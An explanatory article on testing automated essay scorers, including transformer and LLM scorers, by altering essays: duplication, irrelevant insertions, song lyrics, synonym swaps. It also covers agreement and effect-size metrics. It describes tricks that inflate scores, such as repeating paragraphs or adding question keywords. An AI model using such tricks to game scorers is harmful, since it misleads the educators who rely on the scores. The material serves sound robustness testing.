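# Stress-testing automated essay scorers by altering student essays

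## How automated essay scorers work and why agreement with human raters is not enough

An automated essay scorer is a computer program that scores student essays on the scale that human raters use for the same task. Its input is the text of the essay and, in some systems, the essay question or the scoring guide. The score is usually holistic, meaning a single score for the whole essay, though some programs add separate scores for grammar, organisation or content. Developers have built such programs since the 1960s, mostly by collecting essays that people have already scored and fitting a program whose scores come close to theirs.

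Automated essay scorers are usually judged by how closely their scores match those of human raters. Researchers also test them by altering a student's essay in a way that should lower the score or leave it unchanged, then recording what the scorer does. These tests are needed even when a program agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other, because of how scorers produce their scores and what the usual measure of agreement leaves out.

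### Where automated scorers are in use

On the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), an engine gives every English-language written response its first score, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The agency requires the engine to match human scorers as often as they match one another, and to produce a similar distribution of scores. People then rescore at least 25 percent of the responses. A response also goes to a person when the engine's confidence is low or when the text is unusual, for example if it is very short or consists mostly of duplicated passages. If a person has scored a response, the human score counts.

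More than 3.2 million students took the STAAR reading tests in spring 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Requests for rescoring rose to 64,489, from 21,620 the year before, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had assigned 58 percent of the scores that went up, and people had assigned 42 percent. Computers score roughly three-quarters of the written responses, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, so they do not look worse than human scorers on these figures. But the comparison is weak because borderline responses go to people and districts chose which tests to send back.

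Other testing programmes divide the work differently. As of September 2025, a computer gives the first score to Massachusetts essays in grades 3–8 and people check 10 percent of them, while every grade 10 essay gets one score from a computer and one from a person (Massachusetts DESE, *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*). Government Technology reported that an automated system alone scored about 90 percent of the essays on New Jersey's state tests in one year. ETS changed its TOEFL test of English in January 2026, and its own engine now scores the writing and speaking answers. Human raters supply training scores and oversee the results, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025). Duolingo also scores its English test with automated models.

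### Four kinds of scorer

The oldest scorers work with hand-built features. A developer decides which properties of a text to count, and a regression finds how much weight each count should carry. A very small scorer of this kind might look like this:

score = b₀ + b₁ × (number of words) + b₂ × (average sentence length) + b₃ × (errors per 100 words)

The regression chooses the values of b that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and human scores across the training essays. Many of the features stand in for qualities the program cannot measure. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) give the example of connectives such as "therefore" as a sign of argumentative structure, and the ratio of different words to all words as a sign of a rich vocabulary. The best-known commercial scorer of this type is e-rater,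 which was released in 1999 according to ETS's *Conversation about AI and the TOEFL iBT Test with Kara McWilliams*. Researchers more often use EASE, an open-source program maintained by the online-course provider edX. Its features include part-of-speech tags, short word sequences and the overlap in words between the essay and the essay question.

Neural networks made the hand-built list unnecessary. A recurrent network processes an essay word by word and updates a row of numbers, its state, at each step. LSTM-MoT, by Taghipour and Ng, averages these states over the whole essay and converts the average into a score. SkipFlow, by Tay and colleagues, also uses states from different points in the essay, which its designers intended to capture coherence. A memory network by Zhao and colleagues stores sample essays for each score level and uses them to score new ones, somewhat as a rater consults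 the sample answers in a scoring guide. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested all three alongside EASE in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*. They cite reported improvements over EASE of 5.6 percent for LSTM-MoT and 6 percent for SkipFlow, while the memory network did better than EASE on seven of eight essay questions.

Transformers are neural networks that compute a representation of each word from the words around it. Their developers first train them on large amounts of general text, and a scoring team then fine-tunes them by continuing the training on scored essays. Ravindran and Choi fine-tuned a transformer named DeBERTa. They attached a small two-layer network that turns the representation of the whole essay into a number from 1 to 6, and trained both parts together on human scores. The fifth scorer that Kabra and colleagues tested,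 by Liu and colleagues, uses sentence representations from an earlier transformer, BERT, to score meaning, coherence and relevance to the question, and combines these scores with hand-built features. Cambium Assessment, a testing company, stated in 2022 that its production scoring included transformers.

Ravindran and Choi count DeBERTa among the large language models (LLMs), but as a scorer it outputs only a number. Generative LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, can instead score essays by following written instructions. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT and Gemini models an essay and the official Estonian scoring guide, which has nine criteria worth 0 to 3 points each, and asked for a score and a short justification. The team did not train the models on scored essays for this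 task, but still reports performance comparable to that of human raters on trial exams from two national cohorts.

An LLM can also supply features for a regression. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes such a system from the company Acuity Insights. The LLM judges whether a response shows certain behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression with visible weights converts those judgments into a score from 1 to 5. The company built the system with 26,571 human-rated responses to a test of personal and professional skills. The responses are short, averaging 54 words in the sample that Walsh and Ivan later altered, so results for this system may not carry over to full essays.

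One reason for the indirect route is control over what affects the score. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) reports that the Duolingo English Test splits writing ability into components and lets each LLM-derived feature influence the score only through its own component. In Europe, there is also legal pressure for control, because the EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Karjus and colleagues conclude that fully automated grading of important exams, without meaningful human control, is not acceptable in Europe.

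### Two collections of scored essays

Most of the experiments use one of two public datasets. One, ASAP, is named after the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation in which EASE placed third among 154 teams. The dataset contains almost 13,000 responses by high school students to eight essay questions, and two people scored each response. Kabra and colleagues describe it as follows.

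| Essay question | Type | Responses | Average words | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argumentative | 1,783 | 420 | 2–12 |
| 2 | Argumentative | 1,800 | 430 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 1,726 | 127 | 0–3 |
| 4 | Reading comprehension | 1,772 | 109 | 0–3 |
| 5 | Reading comprehension | 1,805 | 147 | 0–4 |
| 6 | Reading comprehension | 1,800 | 180 | 0–4 |
| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | 205 | 0–30 |
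| 8 | Narrative | 723 | 710 | 0–60 |

Half of the questions ask for a paragraph or two about a reading passage rather than a full essay. The scoring scales also vary between questions, so one point is a third of the range on question 3 but a sixtieth of the range on question 8.

PERSUADE 2.0 is newer and more uniform. It contains about 25,000 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, each with a holistic score from 1 to 6. Ravindran and Choi trained their DeBERTa scorer on 15,528 of them and tested it on another 10,356.

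### How researchers measure agreement

The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Its formula is:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got score i from the human rater and score j from the program, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, and N is the number of possible scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

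Take ten essays on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Program gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater gives 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater gives 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Seven scores match and three are one point apart. A one-point difference has a weight of 1/4 and a two-point difference a weight of 1, so the observed disagreement is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The expected counts come from the row and column totals. For example, the rater gave three essays a 3 and the program gave two essays a 1, so chance alone would put 3 × 2 / 10 = 0.6 essays in the bottom left cell. Weighting and adding all nine expected counts gives 2.75, so QWK is 1 − 0.75/2.75, or about 0.73. If the program had given a 1 instead of a 2 to the essay that the rater scored 3, QWK would drop to 0.50.

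Developers compare this figure with the QWK between two human raters, which is well below 1. On the Estonian upper secondary exam, an essay goes to a third rater when the first two differ by more than 30 percent. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened to 5.5 percent of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5 percent of 7,672 in 2024.

### How a scorer can agree for the wrong reason

A hypothetical program scores essays only by counting words. It gives a 1 to any essay under 150 words and adds a point at 150 words and at every further 100, up to a maximum score of 6. The ten essays below are invented.

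| Essay | Words | Human score | Word counter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 130 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 210 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 290 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 370 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 330 | 4 | 3 |
| G | 410 | 4 | 4 |
| H | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| I | 580 | 5 | 6 |
| J | 520 | 6 | 5 |

Six scores are off by one point, so the squared differences add up to 6. By chance they would add up to 45. The divisor (N − 1)² cancels out, so QWK is 1 − 6/45, or 0.87, the same figure Ravindran and Choi report for DeBERTa. The example shows that a program can reach a QWK of 0.87 with no information about grammar, argument or relevance if the longer essays in the set tend to be better. They often are, because developing an argument takes words. The example doesn't show that DeBERTa counts words, since scores follow length more closely in these invented essays than they would in real ones.

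The weakness appears when somebody writes with the program in mind. If the student who wrote essay D pastes in the whole text a second time, the word count rises from 290 to 580 and the score from 3 to 6. Real scorers are far more complex than this one, but Ravindran and Choi found that duplicating an essay raised DeBERTa's score too. A proxy can also lose its value without any attempt at cheating. AI tools can now improve some aspects of writing with minimal effort, and ETS's *AI-Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring* argues that the role of those aspects in scoring needs reconsidering, mainly for assignments that students write unsupervised.

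Kabra and colleagues also object that QWK, as a single number for overall agreement, does not show how a scorer handles coherence, factual accuracy, vocabulary and the other things a rater considers. It also does not show whether a scorer fails by overreacting to small changes or by overstability, which means keeping its score when an essay has become clearly worse. They propose continuing to report QWK, together with the results of tests on altered essays.

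Evidence from inside the models supports the first of these objections. Huang and colleagues searched 25 openly available language models for internal directions that correspond to single scoring criteria, such as grammar or vocabulary. They then pushed the models along those directions while scoring essays with a known defect. When an essay had bad grammar, pushing along the grammar direction moved the score hardly more than pushing along the vocabulary direction. The difference was about 2 percent of the effect. This held even for the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters. The study used only 75 human-rated responses and models without fine-tuning, so it cannot settle how operational scorers behave, but it shows that a model can reach fair agreement with human scores without separate control over the criteria behind them.

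Testing specialists call the ability that a test is designed to measure, such as argumentative writing, the construct. A construct-irrelevant feature is a property of the response that affects the score but is not part of that ability. Which features are irrelevant depends on the test. In Texas, language conventions account for up to two of the five points on an extended response, so a scorer that ignored grammar and spelling would be faulty. In the test that Walsh and Ivan studied, spelling, grammar and organisation are not part of the construct, so they should not affect the score.

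Length is harder to classify. The Estonian upper secondary exam sets a length of 400 words, and a very short essay may well deserve a low score because its argument is undeveloped. Extra words that add nothing to the argument should not raise the score, but a program fitted to ordinary essays may never have had to distinguish length from a developed argument. Tests on altered essays therefore check whether a scorer responds to the writing itself or to something that usually accompanies good writing. Unaltered essays seldom show which, because the two mostly occur together.

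## How a negative test is designed

A negative test alters an essay in a way that should not raise its score, so the scorer fails if the score rises. The approach goes back to an ETS study in which people wrote essays to mislead e-rater.

### Writers who tried to mislead e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) studied how e-rater might go wrong if it were the only scorer on an important test. They gave writing experts a description of the program, including the cue words that affected its scores, and invited them to write essays on two questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for graduate schools. For each question, each expert was to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain the predictions.

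*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes the results of one negative test. Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays. E-rater scored every essay, as did two trained readers who did not know what each writer was trying to do. The average of the two readers' scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, served as the score the essay deserved.

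The writers predicted that e-rater would score 30 of the essays too high, and they were right about 26. They predicted that it would score 24 too low and were right about only 10, so inflating a score was much easier than lowering one. The count of 26 somewhat overstates their success, because in six cases e-rater was only half a point above the readers' average, which happens whenever one reader agrees with e-rater and the other gives a point less. In the other 20 cases the gap was at least one point, and in three of those it was at least three points. The two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, while e-rater's scores correlated at only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs.

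The largest gaps between e-rater's scores and human raters' scores came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times, or that repeated one paragraph with a slightly different first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences reordered. Essays that rambled or used faulty logic could also score too high if they contained relevant words and complex sentences. ETS later changed e-rater to flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human raters.

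The study showed what a well-informed person can do, but its design is hard to reuse. Each essay existed in only one version, so nobody could tell which part of it had caused the scoring error. Testing another scorer's weaknesses would also take new writers and new human scores.

### From invited writers to automatic alterations

Software can apply one writer's trick to every essay in a collection. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a framework for measuring how easily test takers could inflate their scores, so that a testing programme could judge the risk before using a scorer. They demonstrated it on open-source short-answer scorers, not essay scorers.

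ETS applied for a patent on such a procedure in 2014 and received it in 2019. The patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), describes software that scores a set of ordinary responses, changes all of them by the same rule and scores them again. The rise in the average score, called the score lift, measures how much a student could gain by making the same change. One rule repeats the whole response. Others add words from the question, add academic vocabulary from a list, or replace words with longer or rarer synonyms. The inventors chose these rules because they do not improve the content, so the average score should not rise.

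The software can also combine rules, as a student might. Two settings for repetition and two for added question words make eight tests, four with one rule and four with both. Three rules with seven, five and six settings make more than 200 combinations, so the patent describes ways to skip unpromising ones. For example, if an essay scores lower with four repetitions than with three, the software does not try five.

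The patent reports an example with three scoring programs and ten questions. For one program, the best combination of tricks raised the average score by more than a point on four of the questions. Repetition alone, in the form of two extra copies of the response, raised that program's scores by an average of only 0.18 points. Tests that apply one alteration at a time may therefore understate how much a determined student could gain.

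A tester who compares each altered response with its original only needs to know how the two scores should relate, not what score the altered version deserves. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) drew on similar ideas from software testing to create CheckList, a framework for testing all kinds of language programs. In one of their experiments, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

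### The steps of a test

Tests of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a property that the scoring guide rewards, such as relevance to the essay question.
2. Choose an operation that damages it, such as inserting sentences about something else.
3. State whether the score should fall or stay the same.
4. Fix how much of the essay to change, and where.
5. Apply the operation to every essay in the set.
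6. Score the altered essays with the same scorer and compare each score with that of the original.

The third step must come before the scoring. Otherwise, if unrelated sentences raised scores, a developer could argue afterwards that the scorer was rewarding general knowledge.

Kabra and colleagues write r for the original response, r′ for the altered response and f for the scorer, so the two scores are f(r) and f(r′), and the score shift is f(r′) − f(r). Two further settings control the alteration. The first, c₁, is the proportion of the response that changes:

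c₁ = |Len(r′) − Len(r)| / Len(r)

Len is the length of the text, which the team sets to 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent. The second setting, c₂, is the position of the change, which can be the first, middle or last third of the response.

The same percentage can add very different amounts of text on different questions. On ASAP question 1, where the average essay has 420 words, a 25 percent addition is about 105 words. On question 4, it is about 27 words, or roughly one sentence. A 10 percent addition there would be 11 words, less than half of an average sentence, so a test that adds whole sentences cannot match the figure exactly. The formula also doesn't measure reordering, since shuffling an essay's sentences leaves its length unchanged.

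Where a test inserts text in an essay affects what kind of damage it does. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested question-answering programs by adding a misleading sentence to a passage, always at the end. At the start, the sentence would have been where readers expect a topic sentence, and in the middle it could have separated a pronoun from what it refers to. An essay test that inserts text in the middle may likewise damage coherence when it was meant to damage only relevance.

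The choice of essays matters too, because a score already at the bottom or top of the scale can move in only one direction. Walsh and Ivan divided the score scale into ten bands and took up to two responses per question from each band, which left room for scores to rise or fall. Simulations showed that they needed at least 500 responses for sufficiently precise estimates, and they ended up with 545.

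None of the steps requires access to a scorer's internals, so Kabra and colleagues could apply the same tests to EASE, LSTM-MoT, SkipFlow, the memory network and the BERT-based scorer. The BERT-based scorer had an advantage on tests of order and relevance because its designers had already considered misleading essays that put well-written paragraphs in the wrong order or do not address the question.

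### One paragraph, three alterations

Suppose that an essay question asks students to propose an improvement to their school, and that the scoring guide rewards relevance, development and organization. One student writes this invented paragraph of 60 words:

> Our school should open its library on Saturdays. Many students share a bedroom and have no quiet place to study. Last winter the library opened for two Saturdays before exams, and every seat was taken. Some people say it costs too much, but one librarian could run it. A quiet room would help the students who need it most.

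**Addition.** The tester inserts a 15-word sentence after the third sentence: "The Pacific is the largest ocean and covers about a third of the Earth's surface." Here c₁ is 25 percent and c₂ is the middle. The score should fall because the new sentence is irrelevant. The insertion also unintentionally makes the next sentence seem to say that the Pacific costs too much. Placing the new sentence at the end of the paragraph would test relevance more cleanly.

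**Repetition.** The tester copies the third sentence, also 15 words long, to the end of the paragraph. Every word is relevant and grammatical, so a scorer that checks only those properties would not detect the problem. The score should fall a little, because the repetition clutters the paragraph and leaves it without a proper ending. It should certainly not rise, since the reader learns nothing new.

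In a deletion test, the tester removes the third sentence, leaving 45 words. The score should fall, because the paragraph has lost its only evidence that students would use the library on a Saturday. Deleting the last sentence would remove almost as many words but should lower the score less, because that sentence mostly sums up. A rule that deletes a fixed share of every essay will sometimes remove an important sentence and sometimes a dispensable one, so it is safer to predict a lower average score across many essays than a lower score for any single essay.

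### The fifteen tests of Kabra and colleagues

A perturbation is a rule-based change of this kind, and a perturbation suite is a set of perturbations applied to the same essays. Kabra and colleagues' suite contains eight additions, three deletions, three modifications and one test that replaces the whole essay.

| Test | What happens to the essay | Property it targets |
|---|---|---|
| AddWikiRelated | Gains Wikipedia sentences related to the question | Development of the topic |
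| AddWikiUnrelated | Gains Wikipedia sentences on other subjects | Relevance to the question |
| RepeatSent | Repeats some of its own sentences | Development without repetition |
| AddSong | Gains song lyrics | Relevance and fit with the context |
| AddSpeech | Gains excerpts from leaders' speeches | Relevance, when the added style is formal |
| AddRC | Gains sentences from the reading passage | Content beyond copied keywords |
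| AddTruth | Gains true but unrelated facts | Relevance of facts |
| AddLies | Gains false statements | Factual accuracy |
| DelStart | Loses its opening sentences | Introduction and development |
| DelEnd | Loses its closing sentences | Conclusion |
| DelRand | Loses random sentences | Organization and transitions |
| ModGrammar | Gains grammatical errors and informal abbreviations | Grammar and formal usage |
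| ModLexicon | Has one word per sentence replaced with a synonym | Appropriate vocabulary |
| ShuffleSent | Has its sentences in random order | Coherence and organization |
| BabelGen | Gives way to computer-generated nonsense | Meaning |

Some of these tests imitate what students do. Kabra and colleagues cite earlier reports that students repeat themselves, copy parts of the question to lengthen an answer, and put song lyrics into exam answers to fool a scorer. A scorer that fails such a test has a weakness that students can exploit. Few students would shuffle their sentences to get a better mark, but the shuffling test still shows whether the order of ideas affects the score.

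AddTruth and AddLies work best as a pair. Both make an essay less relevant by adding unrelated statements, but the team expects the false statements to lower the score more than the true ones. If both tests change the score by about the same amount, there is no sign that the scorer takes factual accuracy into account, even if the score falls both times.

The expected direction of the score change is least certain for AddWikiRelated. Information about the topic can strengthen an essay, so a tester has to assume that sentences picked at random from an article will not serve the student's argument. Kabra and colleagues asked 200 people to score altered essays rather than rely only on their own judgment.

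BabelGen is the only test without an original essay. It uses a program by Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, that turns three keywords into a meaningless essay full of obscure words. There is no original score f(r) to compare with, so the test can only show whether the scorer gives the nonsense a low score.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

An adversarial example is an input that makes a model fail. It usually contains a change that people should not notice. For instance, changing a few pixels can make an image classifier label a bus as an ostrich. The label should stay the same because the picture still shows a bus. In an essay test, however, readers should notice the change, and the score should reflect it. The scorer fails if a quarter of an essay consists of song lyrics and the score stays the same.

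Jia and Liang distinguish two failures in programs that answer questions about a text. An oversensitive program treats two inputs with the same meaning as different, while an overstable program treats two inputs with different meanings as the same. For essay scorers, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, define oversensitivity as a large change in the score after a small change in the essay, and overstability as a small change in the score after a large change in the essay. They found both failures in neural scorers. They could delete 40 percent of the words in essays and change a memory network's scores by less than 1 percent, and they could change a score by 50 percent by adding three words to a 350-word essay.

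The number of changed words is only a rough guide to how much the score should change. Adding "not" to an essay's main claim can reverse its argument, while cutting a long passage of filler may do no harm. The change in the essay's quality is a better guide. Overstability means that the score does not fall when the essay clearly gets worse, and oversensitivity means that the score changes a lot after an alteration that should hardly matter.

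A scorer needs both tests in which the score should stay the same and tests in which it should drop. A program that gives every essay a 3 would pass every test of the first kind, and a program that takes off a point for every alteration would pass every test of the second. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, made the same division for dialogue programs. If a user paraphrases a request, the reply should stay much the same, but if the user asks for no coffee instead of coffee, the reply should change. The two programs they tested on technical-support conversations failed most of the tests in which the reply should have stayed the same and all of those in which it should have changed.

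Applied to essays, the division gives these verdicts:

| Score of the altered essay | If the test expects a drop | If the test expects no change |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lower | Pass | Failure: oversensitivity |
| About the same | Failure: overstability | Pass |
| Clearly higher | Failure | Failure |

Some researchers count a failure only when the altered text scores higher than the original, as in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). This rule is simple and hard to dispute, but it misses overstable scorers whose scores don't change at all. It can also be too strict, because a slightly higher score means little when the replacement word fits the sentence well.

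The score change a tester should expect from swapping in synonyms depends on how the synonyms are chosen. The ETS patent treats longer and rarer synonyms as a trick that should not raise the score. Kabra and colleagues expect a drop, because their software often picks a word that does not fit, such as "a grinning man" for "a happy man". *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), which tested an LLM that marks short answers, used synonyms to check whether its marks remained stable. The synonyms hurt the LLM's performance more than any other alteration, including typing errors. But two answers counted as wrongly rejected showed that a synonym can change the meaning or break the grammar, so the rejections may have been correct. A tester who expects no change should read a sample of the altered texts before blaming the scorer.

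### Why the construct decides what to expect

Adding ten spelling errors to a response should lower its score on a writing test that counts spelling, but not on the test of skills such as teamwork that Walsh and Ivan studied. One question on that test describes two friends who lead a group project and disagree about a strict schedule, and asks how they could have worked better with the group. A student who suggests that everyone agree on the deadlines makes the same suggestion whether or not they spell "schedule" correctly.

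Walsh and Ivan therefore expected spelling errors to make little difference. Their software changed each character with a fixed probability, which they raised from 5 to 50 percent in steps of five points. Of these edits, 40 percent replaced a character with a random letter, 30 percent deleted one and 30 percent inserted one. This is a harsher test than ordinary misspelling because people make more predictable mistakes. With enough errors, the response becomes unreadable and no longer shows any skill, so the score can't be expected to stay the same. In a second test, an LLM rewrote the responses for a higher or lower reading level without changing their meaning. Again the score should stay the same, although a writing test might well reward the more sophisticated version.

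Relevance matters on both kinds of test. To produce off-topic responses, Walsh and Ivan paired each response with a question that it did not answer. The new question was about the same skill in one version and a different skill in the other. They predicted higher scores in the first version, because a response about resolving one conflict may still show some of the behaviour that the scorer rewards in another. Both versions should score lower than the original, but a scorer that gave the two versions identical scores would not be working as its designers intended.

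In a less clear case, Walsh and Ivan add a sentence in which the student promises to approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental manner. Students often memorize sentences like this and use them for any question, which is a reason to expect no gain in score. But respect is relevant to a test of personal skills, and Walsh and Ivan acknowledge that the sentence has some meaning. If the score rises slightly, the scorer may be giving credit for a stock phrase or for a relevant intention, and the test cannot show which.

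## How score shifts are measured and reported

How researchers measure a score rise, such as the one from a stock phrase, partly determines whether it counts as slight or serious. Each altered essay gives one score shift, f(r′) − f(r). Kabra and colleagues altered 2,600 essays, so they had to summarize thousands of shifts for each scorer in a few numbers.

### Counting rises and falls

They use five measures:

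| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N_pos | Percentage of essays whose score rises after the alteration |
| N_neg | Percentage of essays whose score falls |
| μ_pos | Average size of a rise |
| μ_neg | Average size of a fall |
| σ | Standard deviation of the shifts, or how widely they spread around their average |

"Positive" refers only to the direction of the shift, so a high N_pos is a bad result in a negative test. The labels are also inconsistent between versions of the paper. *Calling Out Bluff* (Kumar, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version, gives formulas in which N_neg counts the essays whose score rose, f(r) < f(r′). In the later discussion of results, N_pos is the share that rose.

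The team gives the size of a shift as a percentage of the score range:

shift in percent = 100 × (f(r′) − f(r)) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Without this conversion, an average over all the ASAP questions would mostly reflect question 8, which has the longest scale. Even with it, coarse and fine scales aren't fully comparable. If a scorer gives only whole points on question 3, the smallest possible score change is a third of the range, and any smaller effect goes unrecorded.

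### A worked example

Suppose a tester inserts song lyrics into ten essays and a scorer gives these whole-number scores, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Essay | Original score | Altered score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| I | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| J | 6 | 6 | 0 |

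The rises and falls each total 3 points, so the mean shift is 0 even though the lyrics changed the scores of half the essays. Scores rose for 30 percent of the essays (N_pos), fell for 20 percent (N_neg) and stayed the same for the other 50 percent. The standard deviation of the shifts is √(8/10), or 0.89 points, which shows that scores changed but not in which direction.

Kumar and colleagues also define an absolute mean difference, but their formula adds up the shifts before it removes the minus sign. Rises and falls therefore still cancel, and the result here is again 0. Removing the minus signs first would give (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 10 = 0.6 points per essay.

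The average rise is 1.0 if the tester divides the 3 points by the three essays that rose, and 0.3 if the tester divides them by all ten. Likewise, the average fall is 1.5 or 0.3. The formulas in *Calling Out Bluff* don't make clear which average is meant, because they divide by N, the symbol for all essays, but sum only over the essays that rose or fell.

The results in the same paper settle the matter. When the team added false statements to essays on question 1, LSTM-MoT had an N_pos of 2 percent and a μ_pos of 4 percent of the range. If only 2 percent of the essays rose, the average over all essays could not exceed about 2 percent of the range, even if each of those essays had jumped from the lowest score to the highest. The 4 percent must therefore be an average over the essays that rose. With that reading, the measures fit together:

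mean shift = N_pos × μ_pos − N_neg × μ_neg

For the ten essays, this is 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.

### Ties and rounding

For tests that add content, Kabra and colleagues report that LSTM-MoT has an N_pos of 8.6 percent, meaning that it scored 8.6 percent of the altered essays higher. They infer that it scored the other 91.4 percent lower. This inference ignores unchanged scores, which are what an overstable scorer produces. By the same reasoning, a scorer that never changed a score would have an N_pos of 0 and would seem to have lowered every score.

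In one printed example, an altered essay on question 6, three of the five scorers, including LSTM-MoT, gave the same whole-number score before and after the alteration. The 91.4 percent figure may still be roughly correct if the team compared unrounded scores, because neural scorers produce decimals and two decimals are rarely identical. But that comparison would also count drops too small for a student to notice, such as from 3.42 to 3.41.

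The number of ties therefore depends on when the tester rounds. If an essay moves from 3.4 to 3.6, the shift is 0.2, but the reported score goes from 3 to 4. If it moves from 2.6 to 3.4, the shift is 0.8, but the reported score stays at 3. If the tester rounded the shifts instead of the scores, the first shift would become 0 and the second would become 1. Unrounded shifts are better for studying how a scorer works, while the difference between reported scores shows what a student would gain from a trick.

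### Shifts at each score level

Ravindran and Choi report the mean shift in points, with its standard deviation, for all essays together and then separately for each score that human raters gave. They also show how many essays moved by each whole number of points. In the duplication test, for example, scores rose by a mean of 0.93 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and nearly 80 percent of the essays gained at least one point. Shifts in points are easier to relate to a student's result than percentages of the score range.

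The breakdown by score level is useful because a score near one end of the scale has little room to move further in that direction. When Ravindran and Choi scrambled all the words, essays that people had scored 6 lost 4.29 points on average, but those scored 1 lost only 0.39. The weak essays' scores could not fall much further, which statisticians call a floor effect, so their small loss doesn't show that the scorer was more tolerant of nonsense in them. A ceiling effect limits rises in the same way, and duplication raised the essays at level 6 by only 0.27 points.

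The scale's upper and lower limits also distort the counts. Essay J in the worked example already had a 6, so its score could not rise. Three of the nine essays that could rise did so, which makes 33 percent instead of 30. The difference is small here, but a set with many top essays could make a faulty scorer look sound. Walsh and Ivan provide a useful check by reporting the share of responses that received the lowest possible score, which was 3.7 percent for the original responses and 35 percent for responses paired with a question about a different skill. Responses with the lowest score could not fall further, so the average drop may understate how strongly the scorer reacted.

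### Two versions of Cohen's d

Walsh and Ivan summarize their tests with Cohen's d, which is a difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. The division removes the units, so researchers can compare results from scales of different lengths. In a test on altered essays, however, there are two standard deviations to choose from:

d_av = mean shift / standard deviation of the scores

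d_z = mean shift / standard deviation of the shifts

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, shows how much the choice of standard deviation affects the effect size with an invented example in which ten people rate one film a point higher, on average, than another. The ratings of the two films have standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.95, and dividing the one-point difference by their average gives a d of 1.13. The differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.67, because most people preferred the same film by about the same amount, and dividing by that instead gives 1.50.

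The gap can become much larger. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, describe d_av as a measure of magnitude and d_z as a ratio of signal to noise, because d_z also increases when the shifts become more consistent. If the original and altered scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, their formulas imply that

d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

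When the correlation between original and altered scores is 0.5, d_z and d_av are equal. At 0.9, d_z is more than twice d_av, and at 0.98 it is five times as large. High correlations are likely because an altered essay usually shares most of its text with the original.

DeBERTa's duplication result gives a d_z of 0.93 / 0.3, or about 3. If the scores themselves had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a plausible figure, d_av would be about 0.8. The usual rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, so the same shift is roughly at the threshold for large by d_av and almost four times that threshold by d_z. Lakens calls these thresholds arbitrary and warns against applying them rigidly.

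The term "paired Cohen's d" can refer to more than one calculation. In Pingouin, a Python statistics package, the option for paired data divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Users have to request d_z, which divides by the standard deviation of the score differences, separately. Walsh and Ivan appear to have used the standard deviation of the scores. Duplication lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, with standard deviations of 1.17 and 1.12. This gives a d of −0.25, which matches their reported −0.24 within rounding error. That figure is not directly comparable to a d_z of 3 for DeBERTa. It is fairer to compare the shifts as percentages of the score range, which are −7% and +19% respectively.

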